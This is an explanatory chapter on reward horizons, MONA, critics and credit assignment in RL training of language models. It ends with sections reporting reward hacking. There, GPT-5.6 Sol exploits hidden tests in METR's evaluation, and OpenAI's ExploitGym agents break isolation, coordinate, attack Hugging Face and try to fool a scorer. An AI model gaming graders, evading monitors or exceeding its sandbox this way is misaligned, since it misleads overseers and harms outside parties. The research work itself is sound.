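| Move on | 9 | 18 |
| Wait forever | 8.1 | 81 |

A myopic agent compares 9 with 8.1 and stops waiting, but an agent that adds up the same numbers over many steps waits forever because it counts the expected reward of 10 again at every step it waits.

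Designers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes. In the paper's formula, the agent maximises the immediate rewards over a fixed number of steps plus a single approval at the end, so the distant future still counts only once, through that approval.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training, rated whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

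Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500, with ten random seeds per method. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the program's reward influence how the agent wrote tests. The ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

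After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same constant.

The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, it was already too good at such problems to improve much. They believe the instruction subtly affected what the model explored, so these results may not show how often an ordinary coding model would learn the trick.

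On the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, why the MONA agent doesn't write trivial tests too. Such tests are correct, so they should earn full marks in the first step, and they are the easiest to write. Lindner replied that nothing in MONA pushes the agent toward them, and that the rating model probably gives thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mention only correctness. He thinks this imitates a human overseer fairly well, since a person would find ten identical tests odd. But the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

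Both methods used the same rating model, so the comparison is good evidence that passing the program's reward back to the first step caused the trivial tests. It is weaker evidence that removing this link is enough to prevent hacks. If an overseer rates the first step of a hack as highly as an honest step, MONA does not train the agent to prefer either, and the agent's choice depends on the habits it had before training.

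### Blocking the camera

The second experiment allows longer strategies. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and −0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

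The reward for a second box offsets 100 steps of the time penalty, and the longest episode lasts 50 steps. An agent that plans over the whole episode should therefore block the camera whenever it has time to get both boxes in.

For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues first calculated the best policy under the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. They then used that policy's values. With value iteration and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. Neural networks trained with PPO showed the same contrast in ten trials per method. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the released data for these runs ends with the following rates:

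| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A MONA agent might behave well only because it never discovers the trick of blocking the camera. To test this, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent switched to the intended behaviour in all three trials. MONA therefore removed the reward for the trick, as the theorem predicts.

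The overseer in these runs had perfect knowledge of the intended task, which no real overseer has. Farquhar and colleagues imitated worse overseers by adding random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task consistently. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without reward hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to get any box into the hole, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

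How long a horizon is safe depends on how complicated the hack is. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to block the camera. Designers who don't know what the hack is can't calculate this limit, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward or more hacking. The paper includes a small decision problem in which a one-step agent gets a return of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91, because the path that looks best over two steps goes badly on the third. A myopic agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident, if that step earns a good immediate reward. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

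### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, language models summarised loan applications before deciding on them. They learned to smuggle a forbidden detail into the summary under ordinary training but not under MONA. The researchers then kept the one-step horizon but stopped rating the summary directly. They gave it to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The forbidden detail soon came back. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, but it could still steer the frozen model's decision. In the causal diagram, basing approval on the frozen model's decision adds the missing arrow from a later event to the approval.

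Farquhar and colleagues rank several methods of approving an agent's actions by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves only actions that would help her do so, which restricts the agent to plans she could carry out. In the main experiments, the overseer instead estimates how useful an action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

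Consulting better forecasters carries a less obvious risk. If an overseer bases her approval on a prediction market, traders may notice a hidden signal in the agent's work and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve a hack she doesn't understand, before anyone had observed its outcome.

Real overseers would often be trained models. Heath, an independent researcher, built one for the camera task from two classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The approval was the difference between their predicted probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. But an agent that fails at a simple task may also be too poorly trained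 to discover the hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Filan raised a further objection, which he traced to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges an action by imagining its consequences can misjudge the imagined future too. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest. If she imagines a persuasive book that will sell well, she may approve the paragraph without realising that the book would be propaganda for AI. Myopic training would then reward the first step of a harmful long-term plan. MONA removes the agent's incentive to exploit real future rewards, but it can't correct the overseer's mistakes about the future.

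### What a short horizon leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and one appeared in the programming experiment. In the second step, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The length penalty limited this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to find and fix, if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. If a single step included writing and running an entire program, a lot could go wrong within it. For very capable agents, the longest safe step might be too short to be practical.

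MONA can also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand. An overseer who thought move 37 was a blunder would have given it low approval, and the agent would probably never have learned it. MONA is therefore a poor choice for Go, where the reward is correct. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for future systems whose reward hacking people can no longer detect reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they judged the risks from those systems to be limited.

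A policy can also look ahead without being rewarded for it. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. If a model acquires a lasting goal or character from other parts of its training, it may carry out a multi-step plan that MONA never reinforced. MONA would weaken such a plan only if its steps earned less reward and approval than the alternatives during training.

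### Myopic learners inside an outer loop

The training process may have a longer horizon than its learning algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
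| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. A truly myopic agent should defect, and agents trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their learning rates. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but in large populations the agents often cooperated. The outer loop compares agents by their reward on the last step before each replacement. A steady cooperator gets 0 on that step and a steady defector gets −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to survive.

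Agents learned to cooperate even when the outer loop replaced them after every step, which left no time between replacements for cooperation to raise an agent's later reward. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. Cooperation is therefore correlated with higher reward, even though cooperating lowers the reward on the current step.

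The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, its reward estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, which can keep the two estimates close together. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a game with two actions.

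Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent benefits from its cooperation. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but it remained as high as 20% with ten agents and replacement after every step.

This matters for MONA because developers also run an outer loop when they train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best long-term results. Even if each version learned from one-step rewards, choosing between them can favour behaviour whose benefits come later. The loop in the experiment made many selections and copied the agents' parameters directly, so a developer choosing between a few finished models would exert much weaker selection pressure.

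### Recommenders that change their users

A system that recommends news or videos can get more clicks by finding what its users like, or by changing what they like. Changing what they like takes longer to increase clicks, so a longer horizon should strengthen the incentive to do it.

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which seeing an article on a topic always increases a user's interest in that topic. The recommender learned only to predict each click. In 20 trials, adding population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Better predictions alone don't explain this, because among recommenders with the same accuracy, those with population-based training changed users' interests more when accuracy was above 60%, though less when it was below. Context swapping didn't work well in this experiment.

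*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that maximises long-term engagement. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users toward those preferences.

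Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise all three scores together. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Items scored by | Short horizon, engagement only | Long horizon, engagement only | Short horizon, all three scores | Long horizon, all three scores |
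|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

When the recommenders maximised engagement alone, the one with the longer horizon got more engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that their earlier selves would not have valued. The short-horizon recommender had no incentive to change users for later gain, but its recommendations still moved them in the same direction, to a much smaller degree.

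The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate its users, so the result shows that such manipulation can happen, but not how common it is among real services. The sum is also only one possible measure of what is good for users, since people may be glad their tastes have changed.

The order reversed when the recommenders maximised all three scores. The long-horizon recommender then had the higher sum, 16.05 against 12.90, because it could plan to avoid changes that would lower its later scores. In this simulation, a short horizon limited both the damage from an incomplete objective and the benefit of a better one.

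## Learned values in language-model training

Developers usually train language models with the discount factor γ set to 1, the longest possible horizon, so that a reward counts in full however late it arrives. A model learning to solve mathematical problems, for example, gets a single reward after the last word of its answer. The training algorithm then has to assign credit for that reward among the thousands of choices that led to it. Developers used to train a critic to do this, but many now train without one.

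### Text as a series of actions

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. Every reward is 0 except the last, which is 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't.

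Under these rules, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. The reward stays at 0 throughout the answer, while the value can change sharply from one line to the next. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes by having a model finish the same partial answer many times and counting the successes. In one solution, the model correctly wrote sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992 between those two steps.

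### How PPO uses a critic

PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents, has a critic that estimates these values. For language models the critic is typically a copy of the model with a new final layer that outputs one number. PPO first computes the temporal-difference error at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then estimates the advantage of the token from this error and all the later ones:

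Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

As in TD(λ), λ sets how much the estimate relies on what happened later. Suppose γ = 1. If λ = 0, the advantage of any token before the last is the change in value, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ).

Suppose an answer has three steps. The first is good, the second contains a mistake, and the third uses that mistake and reaches a wrong result, so the final reward is 0. The critic's values before the first, second and third steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

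| Step | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.075 | −0.5 |
| Mistake | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.75 | −0.8 |
| Wrong result | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With λ = 1, the good start gets a negative advantage because this answer failed. But if 80% of answers that begin this way succeed, the average advantage of the first step is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as with λ = 0. The λ = 1 estimate is right on average but much noisier.

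PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It also limits each change. With the common clipping range of 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the training objective.

### How GRPO does without one

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline for all of them. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, one correct answer out of four gives a baseline of 0.25.

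| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The original GRPO includes the division in the last column, which gives extra weight to rare successes. If two of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have received +1 instead of +1.73.

Every token in an answer gets the same credit. If the correct answer has 300 tokens, all 300 get +0.75, including those in any false start. In the three-step answer above, the good start and the mistake would both get −0.25. In effect, GRPO treats the whole answer as one action. When all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

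This crude credit still points in the right direction on average, because good steps appear more often in correct answers, but it is noisy. Some of the noise comes from the baseline. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) calculate that for a prompt the model solves half the time, a baseline made from the other answers in a group of eight has a typical error of 0.19. Doubling the group to 16 only reduces this to 0.13.

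### Wrong baselines and wrong targets

V(sₜ) is a baseline when PPO subtracts it from the real outcome. A wrong baseline does not change the expected update, because it contributes

Σₐ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = 0

where b(s) is the baseline. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

Suppose the model is equally likely to continue a proof with a valid lemma, after which it succeeds 60% of the time, or with a faulty shortcut, after which it succeeds 40% of the time. The true value of the current state is 0.5, but the critic outputs 0.9. With λ = 1, the average advantages are −0.3 for the lemma and −0.5 for the shortcut. Both are negative, but the shortcut's is more negative, so the lemma's probability rises on average. The average increase is the same as with the correct baseline, which would give advantages of +0.1 and −0.1.

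With λ = 0, the critic's estimates of the *next* states serve as bootstrap targets in place of the outcome. Suppose the critic correctly outputs 0.6 after the lemma but overrates the confident-sounding shortcut at 0.7. The advantages are now −0.3 for the lemma and −0.2 for the shortcut, so the model learns to prefer what the critic overrates, at the expense of correct answers.

If the critic keeps learning from outcomes, its estimate of 0.7 should fall toward 0.4 and the preference should reverse. The bias lasts as long as the error does, which may be indefinitely if the critic can't distinguish a faulty shortcut from a valid lemma. At intermediate values of λ, training can rely on the critic more than it seems to. At λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, so almost all the credit comes from the critic's estimates.

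A baseline leaves the objective unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the token it helps to judge or on anything that follows from that token. PPO also clips updates differently for positive and negative advantages, so a baseline that flips an advantage's sign can change which updates are clipped. Even if the objective is unchanged, training may not produce the intended goal. The CoinRun agents learned a different goal even though their reward was correct.

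Some developers use a *process reward model*, which rewards each good-looking step of an answer. This changes the objective, and *Bringing Value Models Back* describes such models as highly susceptible to reward hacking. An estimate of progress can therefore be harmful when used as a reward, even if it would be harmless as a baseline.

PPO with λ = 0 somewhat resembles MONA in that each token's credit is based only on an immediate judgement of its prospects, but PPO's critic learns that judgement from final rewards. If a hack often succeeds, the critic learns to assign a high value to the hack's first step, whereas MONA's overseer must not base her approval on observed results.

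### Why critics fell out of use

A critic as large as the language model adds a lot of computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that a GRPO training step takes about 0.6 times as much computation as a PPO step. GRPO also often does as well as PPO or better when the critic is inaccurate.

Ordinary critics can be very inaccurate. Wang and colleagues checked whether a PPO critic's estimates rose and fell with the true probability of success. Early in training, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time, no better than guessing, and by the last check this had dropped to 45.91%. At the false claim about sin²x, the true value fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

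Poor choices of λ may also have made critics look worse than they are. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that made critic-free training popular, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long answers. They tried 0.999888 on a set of reasoning puzzles. At that setting, 40% of the final reward still reaches the first token of an answer 8,192 tokens long. It did clearly better than λ = 1, even though it lets some of the critic's bias in. (This was a side experiment with two runs per setting, so the exact number shouldn't be taken as a recommendation.)

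One practical drawback of GRPO is that it needs a group of answers to the same prompt, while a critic can evaluate a single answer. GRPO also can't compute any advantages until the slowest answer in the group is finished.

### A critic that reasons first

*Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) tests whether larger critics are better. The researchers froze one language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics to predict its chance of solving a problem from a partial solution. To measure the true values, they had the model finish each of 14,190 partial solutions 16 times. They trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each size.

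Larger standard critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and at every size the error depended heavily on the random seed. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of training separately for each size, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain these results.

Their explanation draws on complexity theory. A standard critic reads the text and outputs its value estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can only compute functions in TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Earlier work had constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard as anything in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no one-pass critic can represent those value functions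 exactly, however many parameters it has. A critic can represent them if it is allowed to write out enough intermediate reasoning first.

The theorem applies to decision problems constructed for the proof. It doesn't show that the value of a half-finished solution to a school competition problem is equally hard to compute, or that it can't be approximated well. The flat results across sizes are consistent with the theory, but they would also be consistent with a critic that learns badly from one right-or-wrong signal per answer.

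The paper's alternative, GenAC (generative actor-critic), uses a generative critic that ends its written assessment with a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic's training reward is 1 − (r − v)², where r is the outcome and v is the critic's number divided by 10. The average reward is highest when v is as close as possible to the true probability of success. For example, if a partial solution succeeds 30% of the time, answering 3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while answering 0 gives 0.7.

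These critics had lower errors than standard ones at every size, improved steadily with size, and varied much less between seeds. However, their prompt gave the size and average success rate of the model they were judging. Without those hints, the 8-billion-parameter critic's error rose from 0.051 to 0.058, still below the standard critic's 0.067. GPT-5, which had the hints but no training for the task, had an error of 0.129. A strong general model can detect a wrong step, but the value also depends on whether the particular policy will recover from it.

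For training, a critic's ranking of possible next steps matters more than its absolute error. Given eight candidate continuations, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time and the standard critic 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

GenAC improved the trained model only slightly. It averaged 51.9% across six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. Three runs of GRPO averaged 50.0%, and three runs of PPO with a pretrained standard critic averaged 50.9%, with a best run of 51.2%. GenAC's full training also took about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO's. Its lead was still growing when training ended, so longer runs might widen the gap, but GRPO might also improve with more computation.

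### Three other sources of value

Venkatraman and colleagues keep the one-pass critic but give it information that the policy doesn't receive. In their Sudoku task, the model fills in one cell per turn, and the critic also receives the solved grid. Without the solution, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be solved. When the task is to predict what programs do, the critic receives the other three answers in the group and their rewards. The method uses λ = 1, so the extra information affects only the baseline and doesn't change the best policy.

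This critic beat an ordinary one in all four settings and beat GRPO in all three where the model wrote groups of answers. The ordinary critic did worse than GRPO on two of them. Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a compromise called TETHER, whose baseline is

(1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's value

The weight ρ starts at 0 and then depends on how well each part predicted earlier rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four of its tasks, though it trailed GRPO on Sudoku. All these models had about 4 billion parameters, and each method was run two or three times. The critics needed two extra eight-processor machines, which doubled the hardware in one setting.

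Wang and colleagues change the shape of the critic's output. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of two probabilities:

P(token | the answer will succeed) / P(token | the answer will fail)

At a value of 0.5, the odds of success are 1 to 1. If the next token is three times as likely in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises to 0.75. Each token multiplies the odds in this way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The critic in tracking-value PPO (TPPO) therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability. Like an ordinary critic, it learns only from final outcomes.

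On Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9% across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO. The evidence for why it works is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same frozen policy, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7%. That difference seems too small to explain an 8.4-point gain over PPO. The gap was larger during full training, when TPPO's advantages agreed in sign with reference values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. TPPO's critic still reads the text in one pass, so the method's success suggests that the limits of one-pass critics are not the whole problem.

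Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, extract a value from the policy itself. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of its starting point. For the policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and drift, Kang and colleagues derive

β log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] − βD(s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where π_ref is the reference model, D(s) is the average log-ratio in that state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side is a temporal-difference error. So at the optimum, how much more likely a token has become since the start of training reveals how much it improved the model's prospects.

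The left-hand side, summed over a whole answer, should equal the final reward minus the value of the prompt. VIMPO estimates the prompt's value from the group's average reward and trains the policy to make the two sides match. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the sum should be 0.75 for that answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. This part of the method still pushes every token in an answer equally hard. A second, PPO-style update assigns credit to individual tokens, using each token's own left-hand side as its advantage. A token therefore gets extra credit partly because training has already made it more likely, so this update could reinforce early errors while the policy is not yet optimal.

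In Kang and colleagues' tests, VIMPO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. When they flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2%. They ran each method once and did not compare VIMPO with PPO.

| Method | Starting model | GRPO | PPO with ordinary critic | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
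| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| VIMPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.4% | not tested | 39.5% |

The scores can be compared only within a row, because the benchmarks and training data differ between rows. Whether GRPO beats an ordinary critic, and by how much, also varies from study to study. The evidence for bringing critics back is promising, but it comes from models of at most 9 billion parameters and mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check.

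### The Value-Gradient Hypothesis

In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (May 2026), Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues argued that critic-free training might carry information about the gradient of the value, even though it isn't designed to. This gradient is the direction in which a change to the model's internal state would raise the expected reward.

Training computes its updates by working backward through the network. In an idealised model, Asadulaev and colleagues prove that the signal passed back to each step equals the value gradient on average. The proof needs several assumptions:

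- The policy, the step from one state to the next, and the reward all change smoothly, and the randomness does not depend on the model's parameters.
- The policy picks an action by adding random noise to a preferred one.
- The advantages count as fixed numbers, and PPO's limit on changes is not active.

Real language models break the first two conditions, because they pick one token from a list and a right-or-wrong reward jumps from 0 to 1. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that in a transformer, the usual design for language models, later positions also draw directly on earlier internal states through attention, so the backward signal can bypass the choice of token. They also give an upper bound on what is lost at each choice, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token.

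However, a signal that travels backward through attention need not carry information about value. Such signals also occur when a model learns to imitate text, where there is no reward. In GRPO, the only information about success is a single number for the whole answer, and the backward signal mainly carries information about how to make the later tokens more likely.

The experiments don't settle this. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained each with GRPO to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. Their formula predicted which checkpoints would gain most, with a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the task needed only one token, and the reward was the probability of that token, which changes smoothly. The experiments therefore didn't test the long answers and abrupt rewards that make credit assignment hard.

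### After training

GRPO trains a language model without a critic, and PPO uses a critic that developers normally do not deploy with the model. The deployed model is a policy that turns text into probabilities for the next token. It receives no reward while it answers users, and it has no separate value estimate to use.

Values still exist as facts about the model, and an observer can estimate them even if the model does not calculate them. Anyone with a program that checks answers can have the model finish a partial answer 128 times, as Wang and colleagues did, and use the fraction of successes to estimate the value at that point in the text. If training came close to the optimum in VIMPO's equation, comparing the model with its reference copy would show how far the value has risen or fallen since the prompt. The observer would still need the prompt's value to calculate the current value.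 VIMPO estimates the prompt's value from a group of complete answers.

The model may also internally estimate its chance of success. It behaves as if it does when it writes, halfway through a proof, that its approach is failing and then starts again. None of these five papers tests whether such an estimate exists or guides the choice of tokens. If developers kept the critic after training to choose between drafts, its errors would directly affect the output, even if it had served only as a baseline during training.

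Because the critic isn't used at deployment, the difference between reward and value matters mainly through its effect on the policy during training. A biased critic can give the policy preferences that remain after the critic is removed. GRPO has no critic and so avoids this problem, but it reinforces whatever earned the final reward. If only one of four sampled answers is correct, and it was reached by cheating, every token in it gets an advantage of +0.75, including those that set up the cheat.

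## What reward hacking by language models shows about their goals

Training that reinforces successful cheating can produce a model that also cheats after training. For example, a user might ask for a list-sorting program and supply three tests. The model might then write a program that recognises the three test lists and returns the expected answers, which passes every test but can't sort any other list. Researchers disagree about what goal, if any, explains this kind of reward hacking.

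### Three explanations of the same cheating

A language model that cheats may have a high score as its goal, and cheat because it predicts that cheating will score well. Its goal may instead be something that accompanied reward during training, such as passing tests, much as the critic trained on CoinRun assigned high value to the end wall. Or the model may only have habits. In that case, reward strengthened its tendency to write special cases, and it now writes them whenever a problem looks familiar.

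All three explanations predict that the model would write the cheating program, so we can't tell from the program which one is right. Suppose the model now learns that the tests no longer count and that a reviewer will score the program by reading it.

| Explanation | The tests no longer affect the score | The model believes nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a high score | Writes whatever will please the reviewer | Has no reason to cheat, or to do the task well |
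| It wants tests to pass | Still makes the tests pass | Still makes the tests pass |
| It has habits | Writes special cases if the problem looks familiar | Writes special cases if the problem looks familiar |

Blocking the usual shortcut would help to show whether a model wants tests to pass or only has a habit of using that shortcut. A model that wants tests to pass should look for another way to make them pass, which a model with only the habit has no reason to do.

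The explanations can also be true of one model in different situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and not in ordinary conversation. (A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

### Cheating in METR's tests

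METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

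The model cheated so much that METR couldn't measure its ability reliably. METR wanted to estimate the length of the tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

This behaviour looks more flexible than a habit of writing special cases, because each exploit fitted a particular task. But reward could also have strengthened a broader habit, such as looking for hidden tests whenever a task is hard. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. All three explanations are consistent with this, because wording can change both what a model expects the grader to check and how familiar the task looks. METR was mainly measuring capabilities, and its summary reports no test that changed what the model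 believed about scoring.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected cheating would therefore not show that a model's goals had improved. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.)

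### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three researchers work at METR and the other at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

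The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. AI analysis tools sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and often found the two motives hard to tell apart.

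A mistake by the agents is more revealing than these counts. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks as intended, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer reached this way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer. OpenAI used no such check, so as far as the investigators understand, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answers.

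An agent that only wanted the correct answer could have stopped once it had one. These agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer, as we'd expect if they wanted a high score. Their behavior is harder to explain as a habit, unless the habit is as general as working out what the scorer checks and passing those checks, and a habit that general differs little from a goal.

Some agents, however, ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. An agent that wanted only its own high score would not do this unless it had nothing to lose. Some did reason that they had little chance left of succeeding, but others wrote about helping their peers. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests.

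Most of these agents also couldn't choose between a high score and honest completion of the task, because agents with impossible tasks did most of the early searching for ways to cheat. The incident shows that they would cheat when they could not succeed honestly, but not that they would prefer cheating if honest success were possible.

### Hacking learned from honest answers

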